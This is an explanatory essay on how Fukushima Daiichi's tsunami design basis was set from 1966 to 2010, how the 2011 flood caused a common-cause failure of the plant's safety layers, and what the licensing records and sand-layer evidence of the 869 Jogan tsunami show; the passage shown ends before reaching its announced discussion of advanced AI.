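# Fukushima Daiichi's tsunami design basis: how it was set, why it failed and what it implies for advanced AI

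## The accident and the idea of a design basis

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in the 1960s and 1970s on the Pacific coast of Fukushima Prefecture, in north-eastern Japan. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off that coast caused a tsunami that was about 13 metres high when it reached the plant. The flood cut off almost all electricity on the site. Within three days the fuel in three reactors had melted, and within four days hydrogen explosions had wrecked three reactor buildings. The government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave.

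Under its 1966 licence, the plant had to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, still less than half the height of the tsunami that hit the plant. The size of the wave explains only part of the damage, and the rest follows from the plant's layout and from what engineers expect a licence figure of this kind to do.

### Design basis and exceedance

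No plant can withstand everything, so designers and regulators settle on a design basis, the set of events, each with a stated size, that a plant's licence requires it to withstand without serious harm. Some of these events start inside the plant, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. Others, called external hazards, start outside the plant's own systems, such as earthquakes, floods and tsunamis. A beyond-design-basis event is larger than the events in the set or falls outside it. The boundary is a legal one and does not guarantee that events beyond it are rare.

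Engineers are therefore supposed to look beyond the design basis. In a draft safety guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2019), which publishes nuclear safety standards, explains that analysts examine hazards above the design level to find out how much margin a design has and where its cliff edges lie. A cliff edge is a point beyond which a small increase in a hazard causes a very large increase in damage. For example, floodwater just below a doorsill does nothing to the cellar, but another ten centimetres can fill it.

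There are two main ways to choose the size of a design event. In deterministic hazard assessment, designers choose a worst credible event and design for it. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), common international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to take the largest earthquake in the historical record, raise its magnitude to allow for the shortness of that record, and assume that it would strike at the closest point to the site. Designers treat the resulting single figure as an upper bound, without estimating how often it might be exceeded. Probabilistic hazard assessment estimates the annual frequency of exceedance for each size, which is the chance per year of a larger event. These estimates form a curve, and designers pick a frequency and read off the corresponding size.

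A design basis set deterministically still has some frequency of being exceeded, even if nobody has calculated it. In the 1990s researchers compared the earthquake design bases of existing plants with probabilistic results and found average recurrence periods from 1,000 to 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. The recurrence periods of plants with formally similar protection thus differed by up to a factor of a hundred. A recurrence period of about 10,000 years is now the usual target for such hazards.

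Ten thousand years sounds like a long time next to the life of a plant, but the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one exceedance while the plant is running. If the annual frequency is *p*, the chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years, if the years are independent, is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times. Hence:

P(at least one exceedance in *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

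If a plant runs for 40 years and floods above its limit have a frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.4%. At one in 1,000 per year, it is about 4%. As long as this chance is small, it is close to the annual frequency times the number of years, so a tenfold error in the frequency causes about a tenfold error in the risk. The risk also adds up across a fleet. For ten plants on coasts far enough apart to count as independent, a frequency of one in 1,000 per year means roughly a 33% chance that at least one of them meets a flood above its limit in 40 years.

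The formula assumes that *p* is known and stays the same from year to year. Neither assumption is safe for rare natural events, because the written record is far shorter than the recurrence period and a fault may become more likely to slip as strain builds up. High and low estimates of *p* also do not cancel out. If experts are evenly split between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the 40-year chance is the average of 0.4% and 4%, a little over 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate.

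Because any single limit can be wrong, nuclear engineers also rely on defence in depth, a series of protective layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The IAEA lists five. The first is sound design and operation, which prevents faults, and the second is systems that catch deviations early. The third is the engineered safety equipment, such as emergency cooling, that brings the plant to a safe shutdown after an accident within the design basis. The fourth limits a severe accident and protects the containment, the strong shell around the reactor. The fifth is the off-site emergency response.

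The scheme is strong when its layers fail independently, because their probabilities of failure multiply. Three independent layers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several layers at once, so their failures are not independent and this calculation no longer holds.

### The site and its heights

TEPCO measures heights at the plant from Onahama Peil (O.P.), the construction datum of a port about 50 km to the south, which lies 0.727 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres above this datum. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock and built Units 1 to 4 on ground at O.P. +10 m and Units 5 and 6 at +13 m. The IAEA attributes the choice mainly to the cost of pumping cooling water uphill for as long as the plant runs. Digging down also let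 TEPCO place the foundations on firmer strata.

The seawater pumps stood lower still, on a strip by the shore at +4 m. They carried waste heat from the reactors to the ocean, and most of the emergency diesel generators also needed seawater cooling. The generators and the switchgear, the panels that route power to the equipment, were mostly in basements. Some generators at Units 1 and 2 were at +1.9 to +4.9 m, five to eight metres below the surrounding ground.

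This arrangement made sense on a "dry site", one where all equipment important to safety sits above the design flood. The ground, at +10 m, was almost seven metres above the design tsunami of 3.1 metres, so a tsunami of that height would not reach the doors. A basement is also a good place for heavy machinery in an earthquake, because the bottom of a building shakes less than the top.

Accounts of the 2011 flood use two measures. Tsunami height is the water level at the shoreline. Inundation height is the water level on the site, which can be metres higher because moving water climbs when it meets a slope or a wall. TEPCO engineers surveyed the marks on the buildings for the company's *Report on investigation results regarding tsunami generated by the Tohoku-Taiheiyou-Oki-Earthquake*, of July 2011. Around Units 1 to 4 they found inundation heights of O.P. +11.5 to +15.5 m, which means water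 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep, and +16 to +17 m in a few spots. Around Units 5 and 6 the water was at most about 1.5 metres deep.

The tsunami height of about 13 metres is less well supported. The wave damaged the gauge at the shore, so TEPCO calculated the height with a computer model fitted to flood marks, tide records and ground movement along a long stretch of coast. It is still the right number to compare with the estimates of 3.1 and 6.1 metres, because those are also shoreline levels. The figure of 14 to 15 metres used in some early comparisons is closer to the water marks on the site.

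### 11 March 2011

The earthquake began at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically within about a minute; Units 4, 5 and 6 were already down for maintenance. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which needs cooling for a long time afterwards. By 14:48 the plant had lost grid power. Seven transmission lines served it, but six came from the same substation and several shared pylons. The collapse of one pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6.

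Twelve of the site's 13 diesel generators then started as designed. The other was out of service for inspection.

The first tsunami wave passed a gauge 1.5 km offshore at 15:27, but the second did the damage. TEPCO's engineers later reconstructed the second wave's arrival from the gauge and 44 photographs, after working out that the camera's clock ran about seven minutes fast. TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* puts the start of large-scale flooding on the +10 m ground at about 15:36:17. Storage tanks there were submerged less than half a minute later.

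TEPCO found no damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings. The water came in through doors, equipment hatches, the generators' air intakes, and the holes where cables and pipes pass through walls. One of the 13 generators remained usable, and the others did not all fail in the same way.

| Generators | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 2A, 3A, 3B | Turbine building basements | Water flooded the generators |
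| 4A | Turbine building basement | Already out for inspection; water flooded it too |
| 2B, 4B | Ground floor of a shared building, air-cooled | Generators stayed dry, but water flooded their switchboards in the basement |
| 5A, 5B and two at Unit 6 | Basements at Units 5 and 6 | Generators stayed dry, but water disabled auxiliary parts on which they depended |
| 6B | Ground floor of its own building, air-cooled | Kept running |

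TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s as a precaution against severe accidents. They differed from the plant's other generators in cooling and height, but two of the three still fed their power through a basement.

This left Units 1 to 5 in station blackout, without alternating-current power from either the grid or the plant's own generators. Regulators in several countries had planned for station blackout since the late 1980s, typically by requiring plants to cope for four to eight hours on batteries. Their rules generally assumed that the batteries would work. At Fukushima Daiichi the water also knocked out the direct-current supply of Units 1, 2 and 4, and with it most of the instruments and controls. Unit 3's batteries, which stood slightly higher on a basement mezzanine, survived, as did the direct-current supplies of Units 5 and 6.

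The reactors then failed at different times. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a tank of water that could absorb the reactor's heat for about ten hours without power. Operators had been closing its valves from time to time to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and they had just closed them when the wave cut the power needed to reopen them. At Unit 2 a steam-driven pump that nobody could control kept the core cool for nearly three days, much longer than anyone would have expected. Operators at Unit 3 could control their pumps until the batteries ran down. After about 34 hours they shut off the last pump, fearing that it would break, and could not get enough water in by other means.

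The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that all three meltdowns occurred within 72 hours of the loss of power. Overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which leaked from the containments into the reactor buildings. Unit 1's building exploded on 12 March and Unit 3's on 14 March. Unit 4's reactor held no fuel, but its building exploded on 15 March because hydrogen had crossed from Unit 3 through shared systems. Units 5 and 6 shared power from generator 6B and reached a stable cold state on 20 March.

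### Why ten metres was a cliff edge

The earthquake also exceeded the design basis. Seismometer readings in the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* show that shaking at the base of Units 2, 3 and 5 was stronger than the design basis by up to about 25%. The safety systems kept working until the water arrived. This evidence is incomplete because workers had not finished inspecting for earthquake damage when the wave struck, and flooding and radiation later kept them out of parts of the plant. But the generators had started and carried their load, which supports the view that the structures had margin beyond the design basis. With such margin, a quarter more shaking produces somewhat more stress.

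The plant had no such margin against flooding. The first step was at +4 m, the level of the ground under the seawater pumps, where TEPCO had raised some equipment to allow for its newer estimates. A tsunami higher than the pump motors but below +10 m would have caused a serious accident, because it would probably have stopped the seawater pumps and the generators that depended on them. But the layout suggests that the basements of Units 1 to 4 would have stayed dry, as would the switchgear, the batteries and the two air-cooled generators, whose power the operators could have shared between units.

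Once the water rose above +10 m, it reached the doors of four reactor units built on the same level ground, and most of the remaining safety equipment was on the floors below. The plant lost power, and because the switchgear was under water, operators could not have used the grid even if it had been repaired at once. They had already lost the ability to remove heat to the sea. The instruments then failed, so operators could not tell what state the reactors were in, and at times they connected car batteries to get a reading. They mistakenly believed that the spent fuel stored at Unit 4 was overheating and diverted effort there from the reactors that were in trouble.

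The IAEA concluded that the flood defeated the first three levels of defence in depth through a single common-mode failure and left the operators with the last two. Redundancy had protected each unit against the breakdown of one generator or one battery circuit, as the design rules required. It offered very little protection against water on the +10 m ground, because the duplicates stood in the same basements or drew on the same switchboards. The chance of losing all three levels in a given year was therefore at least the annual frequency of a flood well above +10 m, however reliable each machine was. If that frequency was one in 1,000, the risk over 40 years was about 4%, and more generators in the basements would not have reduced it.

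## Licensing records: how the tsunami height was set

### The 1966 figure

The 3.1-metre tsunami height in the plant's licence came from a tide-gauge reading. In May 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, sent a tsunami across the Pacific to Japan. The water peaked at O.P. +3.122 m at Onahama port, and TEPCO set that level as the height the plant had to withstand. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), no clear guideline on tsunamis existed at the time. A 1970 government guide called for designs that allowed for the largest natural forces expected from past records, and the later units received their licences on the same figure.

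The figure includes the tide, because the gauge measured the sea level that day. The tsunami accounted for about 2.2 metres and the tide for about 0.9. For two later reactors at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's second plant, 12 km to the south, the company added the same 2.2 metres to the average high tide and arrived at 3.705 m. The Daiichi figure thus made no allowance for the 1960 wave arriving at an ordinary high tide, let alone for a larger wave. The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, also object that the Daiichi figure is stated to the millimetre, a precision that no flood estimate can reach even today.

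The IAEA found that Japanese assessors did not follow the international practice of increasing the magnitude of the largest recorded earthquake and assuming it happens close to the site. The agency put this practice into a guide only in 1979, so the comparison relies partly on hindsight. But two earthquakes above magnitude 9 had struck the Pacific rim before TEPCO got its licence, in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. TEPCO based its design wave on the Chilean one. Japanese experts believed that no earthquake of that size would happen off Japan's north-eastern coast, so the licence did not allow for one there.

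That belief rested on a short record. The earthquake data in the permit documents began in 1611, about 400 years earlier, and led TEPCO to describe the area as one of the least earthquake-prone in Japan. A 400-year record has about a 4% chance of containing an event with a frequency of one in 10,000 per year, and still only about a 33% chance if the frequency is one in 1,000 per year. About two out of three coasts exposed to a thousand-year tsunami would therefore have no such tsunami on record.

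### Lowering the ground

Because the design tsunami was so low, TEPCO saw little reason to stay on top of the 30-metre bluff. It later reconstructed its reasons for digging down to +10 m from documents and interviews with former employees. Digging less would have reduced building costs, but the lower site had firmer strata, cheaper pumping, and easier access to the water intakes and to the wharf where ships unloaded heavy equipment.

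Synolakis and Kânoğlu find much the same reasons in papers that TEPCO filed in 1967. They accept that building the plant closer to bedrock probably reduced earthquake shaking, but they fault TEPCO for not adequately considering Japan's tsunami history, even in qualitative terms.

A former civil engineer who worked on the construction gave TEPCO a somewhat different account. He said engineers had expected nearby earthquakes to cause the largest tsunamis on this coast, until the Chilean tsunami turned out to be higher than any that nearby earthquakes had caused. They knew that tsunamis had been far higher on the Sanriku coast to the north, where one reached 38 metres in 1896, but attributed this to the narrow inlets there, which funnel the water, and to larger earthquakes offshore. The coast at Fukushima is straight, and they thought the earthquakes south of Sendai were small.

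The point about the inlets is sound, and the IAEA also gives coastal shape as one reason for the difference between the two coasts. The point about earthquakes came from the same short record as the licence figure. The engineers had considered tsunamis and concluded that those at Fukushima would be low. If they had underestimated the height by 10 metres, the main buildings would still have been safe at 30 metres, but at +10 m an underestimate of seven metres was enough for the sea to reach them.

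The permit documents did record larger waves. A typhoon in 1965 produced waves of up to 7.94 metres, measured in water 10 metres deep, and TEPCO relied on breakwaters to keep the harbour level below +4 m. Breakwaters work well against storm waves, which have short wavelengths, but a tsunami's wavelength is much longer, and the sea can stay high for minutes behind its front.

### The JSCE method

The licence figure first came under review after a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, in the Sea of Japan, in July 1993. That October the government told utilities to check their plants. In March 1994 TEPCO reported a height of 3.5 metres at Daiichi, with the 1960 tsunami still the largest, and concluded that no changes were necessary. TEPCO also considered the Jogan tsunami of 869 and, relying on a 1990 paper, judged it to be no higher than a tsunami in 1611.

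Eight years later the utilities had a common procedure. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional body, published its tsunami assessment method for nuclear plants in February 2002. The method is deterministic and works as follows:

1. Engineers collect records of past tsunamis and build a source model for each one, meaning an assumed location, size and slip of the fault. They adjust the model until the calculated heights match the recorded ones.
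2. They take the sources from a standard set. The method divides the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and gives each zone a maximum magnitude based on an earthquake that has happened there.
3. They vary each source within reasonable limits, changing the position of the fault, its depth, the direction in which it runs and the angle at which it slopes.
4. They calculate the tsunami from each variant and pick the highest and the lowest water level at the site. The lowest matters because a retreating sea can leave the cooling pumps without water. They also allow for the tide.
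5. They check that the chosen tsunami is higher than every recorded or recalculated historical tsunami at the site.

TEPCO ran 145 simulations for Daiichi. The highest water level, O.P. +5.7 m, came from the zone of the 1938 Fukushima-oki earthquake, whose magnitude TEPCO raised from 7.9 to 8.0 for the calculation. The lowest, −3.6 m, came from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The estimated maximum had nearly doubled since 1966, and its source was now off the coast near the plant instead of across the Pacific.

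The IAEA points out that the JSCE's set of earthquake sources had none in the stretch of the Japan Trench facing Fukushima. The trench, a long way offshore, is where the Pacific plate begins its descent beneath Japan. The method based its sources on recorded earthquakes, and no magnitude 8 earthquake was on record in that stretch. Some experts explained this absence by weak coupling between the plates, which would let them slide past each other before much strain built up. It was equally consistent with large earthquakes there being so rare that nobody had recorded one. In July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, the government's earthquake research headquarters judged in its long-term evaluation that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench.

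The 145 simulations could not make up for this gap. Varying a fault's depth or angle shows how uncertain the tsunami from a known earthquake is, and the method did this thoroughly. But it does not test whether the list of earthquakes is complete, and more variants of the 1938 earthquake would not have produced one at the trench.

The method was also limited to tsunamis caused by earthquakes. It left landslides and volcanoes for later work, along with the force of the water, floating debris and shifting sand. Its flood level excluded any sinking of the land, although TEPCO modelled this itself. In 2011 the ground at the plant dropped by about 0.66 metres before the water arrived, which lowered the +10 m level to about +9.3 m.

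### The margin

As TEPCO describes the JSCE method, its safety margin comes from varying the fault parameters, with no separate safety factor applied to the calculated height. The variation is meant to cover uncertainty about the source, numerical errors and errors in the seabed data. TEPCO states that the resulting height is on average twice that of the largest historical tsunami near a site. For this reason, several of its employees believed that the estimate already included a comfortable margin.

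Design heights that average twice the historical maximum leave a comfortable margin where the record includes the kind of earthquake that matters, but at Fukushima that maximum was too low a starting point.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu contrast this with earthquake engineering, where American standards call for a factor of 1.5 on ground motion and a factor of 2 on the gaps between neighbouring structures. They did not know whether Japan applied these factors, but they would have expected a similar or larger one for tsunamis because floods are harder to predict than shaking. A factor of 1.5 on the 2002 estimate gives about 8.6 metres, which would have flooded the seawater pumps but left the main buildings dry. A factor of 2 gives 11.4 metres, which is above the ground at Units 1 to 4. Even a factor of 2 would have been a crude remedy, but it would have forced TEPCO to consider water around the reactor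 buildings.

In 2002, TEPCO made modest changes, raising the seawater pump motors by 20 centimetres and sealing places where pipes and cables entered buildings. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised all of the pumps or only their motors, or whether the associated electrical parts and instruments would have survived a flood of 5.7 metres.

### Estimates from 2007 to 2010

TEPCO also calculated the tsunami height at Daiichi using source models from the disaster plans of two prefectures. Fukushima Prefecture's model gave about 5 metres, and neighbouring Ibaraki Prefecture's gave 4.7 metres. Both were below 5.7 metres, and TEPCO made no changes. Another company, which ran the Tokai Daini plant in Ibaraki, found that the prefecture's model gave a higher level than its own 2002 estimate, and it raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps.

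The three estimates agreed, but they were not independent. The prefectures had also built their models from historical tsunamis, and neither model had a source at the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO later cited the prefectures' omission as one of its reasons for not acting on higher figures.

In February 2009 TEPCO repeated the JSCE calculation with the same tsunami sources as in 2002 but newer seabed and tide data, which raised the result by 0.4 metres to 6.1 metres. TEPCO again raised the pump motors and worked on their seals.

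| Year | Height at Daiichi (O.P.) | Basis | Change at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | +3.122 m | Gauge reading at Onahama, 1960 Chilean tsunami | Original design |
| 1994 | +3.5 m | Historical tsunamis recalculated | None |
| 2002 | +5.7 m | JSCE method, 1938 earthquake governing | Pump motors raised 20 cm, openings sealed |
| 2007 | about +5 m | Fukushima Prefecture's source model | None |
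| 2007 | +4.7 m | Ibaraki Prefecture's source model | None |
| 2009 | +6.1 m | JSCE method with new seabed and tide data | Pump motors raised again, seals improved |

By then TEPCO had also made internal calculations with other tsunami sources, one of which put the water at 15.7 metres on part of the site. After a large earthquake in Chile sent another tsunami to Japan in February 2010, TEPCO revisited its estimates. It presented the study on 26 November 2010 at a symposium of the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body that supported the regulator. The study did not include the internal calculations. It gave a maximum of 5.7 metres, made up of a 4.4-metre tsunami and a 1.3-metre tide, and TEPCO concluded that it had confirmed the plant's safety by the JSCE method.

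Synolakis and Kânoğlu regard this study as the last chance to avoid the accident. Their main objection is that TEPCO appears to have varied only a magnitude 7.5 source for nearby tsunamis, when they think the design earthquake should have been at least 8.2. The IAEA gives magnitude 8.0 for the governing source in the 2002 calculation, so the accounts differ on how TEPCO defined the event. Synolakis and Kânoğlu were also puzzled that the study gave almost the same height, about 4.4 metres, for a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore.

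They argue that the computer model was too coarse near the plant, where it divided the sea into squares 20 metres across and could not show the breakwater properly. American government modellers routinely used 10-metre squares for places at risk, and a 2010 study of the old harbour at Chania in Greece, a port of similar size, used 2-metre squares. They also object that the plant's modelling seems to have included no calculation of how far the water would climb once it reached the site. It treated a tsunami like water rising in a bathtub, whereas a long wave that meets a vertical wall can rise to more than twice its original height.

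The choice of earthquake affects the calculated tsunami height much more than the fineness of the grid does. The IAEA concluded that the JSCE procedure could give heights that erred on the safe side if the analyst put the right earthquake at the trench, and the 15.7-metre result came from that same procedure. Using a finer grid with the 1938 earthquake would have added detail to a calculated flood that was much too small.

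The clearest sign of a problem was that Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa, a nuclear plant about 120 km to the north, had very different design earthquakes even though they were on the same coast and faced the same trench. Onagawa's operator, a different utility, had used the JSCE method with earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 and obtained a tsunami height of 13.6 metres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call this difference inconceivable to an experienced engineer, because good practice is to assume that the largest known event could happen anywhere along the coast. The IAEA's 2002 guidance called for considering hazards within 150 km of a site.

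Part of the gap between 13.6 and 5.7 metres is justified because Onagawa lies on a V-shaped inlet that makes waves higher, but the shape of the coast cannot explain the difference in magnitude. The problem was also not easy to see from abroad, where Japan had a high reputation in this field. In 2008 the US nuclear regulator ranked Japanese methods of tsunami assessment among the most advanced in the world.

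### The regulator's part

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator from 2001, had no legal authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant or to impose new safety requirements on it, known as backfitting. Japanese law also did not require operators to reassess site hazards periodically, although periodic safety reviews had been normal in several other countries since the early 1990s. TEPCO made its estimates of 2002 to 2009 voluntarily, so they did not alter the licensing documents, which still gave a tsunami height of 3.122 metres in March 2011.

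NISA did not rewrite the licence because it lacked the legal power, but that does not explain why it never asked to see the calculations. It agreed with TEPCO that the JSCE method was adequate, but did not ask any operator to apply it. It also considered the raised pumps sufficient. The IAEA notes that in nine years NISA did not take up either the jump in the estimate or the change of source.

NISA did use its influence on earthquake safety. In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that set review guidelines, issued new seismic design guidelines, and NISA told all operators to re-check their plants against them, in what were known as back-checks. The guidelines treated a tsunami as something that accompanies an earthquake, and required a plant to stay safe in a tsunami that could be expected to strike "very scarcely" during the plant's life. They did not define "very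 scarcely" or prescribe a way to calculate such a tsunami, and NISA's letter to the operators did not specifically mention tsunamis.

TEPCO then left tsunamis to the end of the process. In July 2007 an earthquake shook its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the other side of the country, harder than the designers had assumed, and NISA added new instructions. To reassure the public quickly, TEPCO submitted interim reports on ground motion and the main reactor equipment, beginning with Unit 5 in March 2008. It left tsunami safety and the stability of slopes and foundations for the final report. Geological surveys took longer than planned, and every utility needed the same few specialists. By December 2010 TEPCO internally planned to finish the final reports around fiscal year 2015, and the IAEA gives 2016 as the date for the tsunami evaluation. The plant's flood protection would have been formally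 reviewed about ten years after the order.

In June 2009 a member of NISA's expert panel asked why the interim report for Unit 5 ignored the Jogan tsunami. NISA answered that the final report would deal with tsunamis. In July it accepted the ground-motion results and added that utilities should act on new tsunami research as it appeared. In August and September TEPCO showed officials a calculation based on the Jogan tsunami. On 7 March 2011, four days before the accident, it also gave them its higher trial results. According to TEPCO, the officials said they might issue an instruction later but did not demand immediate measures.

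TEPCO's explanation of its delay is partly persuasive. Its staff complained that operators had to propose a design tsunami, which the government then judged without stating any criteria. So in 2009 the company asked the JSCE to decide how to treat the disputed tsunami sources, and kept using the existing method in the meantime. This left the decision with a professional society that had no regulatory duty. NISA was waiting for TEPCO's final report and TEPCO was waiting for the JSCE, while the plant operated with protection sized for 6.1 metres.

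### Where the records conflict

TEPCO and the IAEA disagree about whether the government ever approved the higher figures. TEPCO writes that it reported the 2002 result to the government, which approved it that March, and that the later heights were in effect its design criteria. The IAEA, which met with NISA in 2011 and with NISA's successor in 2014, reports that TEPCO did not formally submit its JSCE results, and that NISA knew of them but neither approved nor rejected them. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in which a senior NISA official confirmed that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed the calculations.

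Both versions could be partly true. TEPCO may have briefed officials, heard no objection and taken that as approval. By TEPCO's account, something similar happened with the 1994 check, when officials passed on the approval by word of mouth after a closed committee meeting. The IAEA does not mention that check, and states that nobody reassessed the tsunami hazard between 1966 and 2002. TEPCO and NISA each had reason to say the other made the decision, but they agree that nobody changed the licence.

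Licensing records are good evidence for numbers, dates and the assumptions behind a calculation, but weaker evidence for motives. TEPCO's account of why it lowered the ground depends partly on interviews it held some 45 years later, after the accident. The records are also a poor guide to whether TEPCO could reasonably have left out the trench. The IAEA found that the limit of about magnitude 8 for trench earthquakes had little tectonic justification and came mostly from the list of past earthquakes. Evidence from before 1611 is needed to tell whether the gap in that list reflected the behaviour of the fault or the shortness of the record.

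## Geological evidence of larger earthquakes and tsunamis

The written record of this coast goes back further than 1611, though with long gaps. The *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, an imperial court chronicle, describes a violent earthquake in July 869, in the Jogan era. The sea then flooded the Sendai plain and the town of Tagajo, about 100 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, and drowned about 1,000 people.

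Scholars had studied the Jogan tsunami long before TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi. *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (Sugawara, Goto and colleagues, 2012) dates the first study of the chronicle that records it to 1906, and the first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude, 8.6, to 1951, fifteen years before TEPCO got its licence. In 1974 Soloviev and Go listed the event, again at 8.6, in their catalogue of tsunamis in the western Pacific. They drew on 19 earlier studies and gave the tsunami an intensity of 4, one of their highest values for Japan. Intensity on their scale is log₂(√2 × *H*), where *H* is the average height of the water in metres, so a 4 means about 11 metres.

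Synolakis and Kânoğlu stress the catalogue's date because some people argued after the accident that nobody had documented the Jogan tsunami until 2001. They also point out that the JSCE did not list it among the catalogues that engineers should consult.

However, the early magnitude estimates were rough because researchers made them by comparing the damage described in the chronicle with damage from modern earthquakes. The chronicle also gives no water heights. An engineer in 1966 could have learned that a very large tsunami had hit the coast to the north, but could not have calculated a water level for Fukushima from that.

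### The sand layers

Geologists began to fill in the missing measurements in the late 1980s. A large tsunami picks up sand from the beach and drops it inland, and in a marsh peat then buries the sand. Researchers dig trenches or take cores in rice fields on former marshland and look for a sand layer between two layers of peat. They identify a tsunami by several signs:

- The layer becomes thinner inland and continues far from any river, which makes a river flood unlikely.
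- It contains the shells of diatoms, microscopic algae, of species that live in salt or brackish water.
- Radiocarbon dates from plant remains above and below it bracket the year of the flood.
- For the Jogan tsunami, ash from a volcanic eruption in 915 lies just above the sand.

By 2001 geologists at Tohoku University had traced the Jogan sand more than 4 km inland on the Sendai plain. They had also found a layer two centimetres thick at Soma, about 40 km north of the plant. Two older layers lay below the Jogan sand at Sendai, one from around the first century BC or AD and one from around 800 BC. The geologists concluded that a very large tsunami struck the plain every 800 to 1,100 years. More than 1,100 years had passed since 869, and they warned that the chance of another was high.

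In a computer simulation of the tsunami, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake on a fault 200 km long sent waves up to 8 metres high into Sendai Bay within half an hour. The simulated fault was in the crust above the plate boundary, but later researchers favoured a fault on the boundary itself.

A government programme that started in 2005 paid for many more surveys. Sugawara and colleagues report that, before March 2011, researchers had found the Jogan sand in all 13 areas where they had looked between Ishinomaki, north-east of Sendai, and Namie. They found it in 2008 at the Namie site, which is about 6 km north of Fukushima Daiichi.

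In the same year Satake and colleagues, at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), published source models for the tsunami. They tried several faults and kept those whose calculated floods covered the known sand deposits. The Association of Japanese Geographers (2011) describes two that fitted. One had 10 metres of slip on a fairly small fault. The other had 7 metres of slip on a fault 200 km long and 100 km wide, which stretched from the Oshika Peninsula near Onagawa, past the plant, to Onahama.

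An earthquake's seismic moment *M*₀ is the rigidity of the rock times the area of the fault times the slip, and its moment magnitude is ⅔ log₁₀ *M*₀ − 6.0, with *M*₀ in newton-metres. With a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, Satake's larger fault gives a moment of 4.2 × 10²¹ newton-metres and a magnitude of 8.4.

This magnitude was a minimum. The models used only deposits from Sendai Bay, and according to the Association of Japanese Geographers, researchers expected to raise it if they found sand along more of the coast. The 200 km fault could also explain the sand at Soma and Namie, so they did not yet have to enlarge it.

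### TEPCO's boreholes

TEPCO received a draft of Satake's paper in 2008. The final paper concluded that more surveys were needed to determine the source model, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International based on TEPCO's information. From November 2009 to March 2010, TEPCO surveyed five places on the Fukushima coast. It found sand from the Jogan tsunami at the two places north of the plant and none at the three to the south, and submitted the result to the Japan Geoscience Union in January 2011.

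The survey was reasonable, because sand at the southern sites would have shown that the tsunami flooded the coast on both sides of the plant. But finding no sand there did not show that the coast had stayed dry. Much of this shore is cliff, and its only lowlands are near rivers, where erosion, floods and farming can destroy a thin layer of sand. Most research teams that failed to find the Jogan sand did not conclude that it was absent, according to Sugawara and colleagues, whose map marks such places as "not determined".

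Sugawara and colleagues list five sites from a 2011 survey. Their positions suggest that these are TEPCO's. The 2011 tsunami flooded two of the three southern sites. It may have been larger than the Jogan tsunami, so this does not prove that the earlier wave reached them. But it does show that the three southern boreholes were poor evidence that tsunamis could not reach the coast south of the plant.

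The plant stood between the two groups. The nearest sand was at Namie, and the nearest of the southern boreholes was about 10 km away, at Tomioka. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that TEPCO found the northern deposits at heights of 0.5 and 4 metres and treated them as unimportant. These are minimum heights for the tsunami, since water usually goes further and higher than the sand it leaves.

### The 2002 long-term evaluation

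Work on the sand layers concerned one tsunami off Sendai and Fukushima, while the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (HERP) used the earthquake record of the whole trench to assess the danger. HERP's Earthquake Research Committee published its long-term evaluation on 31 July 2002, as part of a plan for a national map of earthquake danger.

One class of event in it mattered most for Fukushima. In a tsunami earthquake the fault slips unusually slowly, so people on land feel only mild shaking before a large tsunami arrives. The 1896 earthquake off Sanriku was of this kind and killed about 22,000 people. HERP's *Long-term evaluation of seismic activity from off Sanriku to off Boso* (2002) reaches its probability for such earthquakes as follows:

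1. Three had struck near the trench in about 400 years: off Sanriku in 1611 and 1896, and off the Boso Peninsula, near Tokyo, in 1677. That makes one every 133 years along the whole 800 km of trench.
2. The committee assumed that the chance is the same every year. This gives about 20% in the next 30 years and about 30% in the next 50.
3. The 1896 fault was about 200 km long, a quarter of the zone. A given 200 km stretch should therefore have such an earthquake once in about 530 years, which gives about 6% in 30 years and 9% in 50.
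4. The expected size was a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2. Seismologists calculate tsunami magnitude from the heights of the waves instead of from the shaking, and calibrate it to match moment magnitude.

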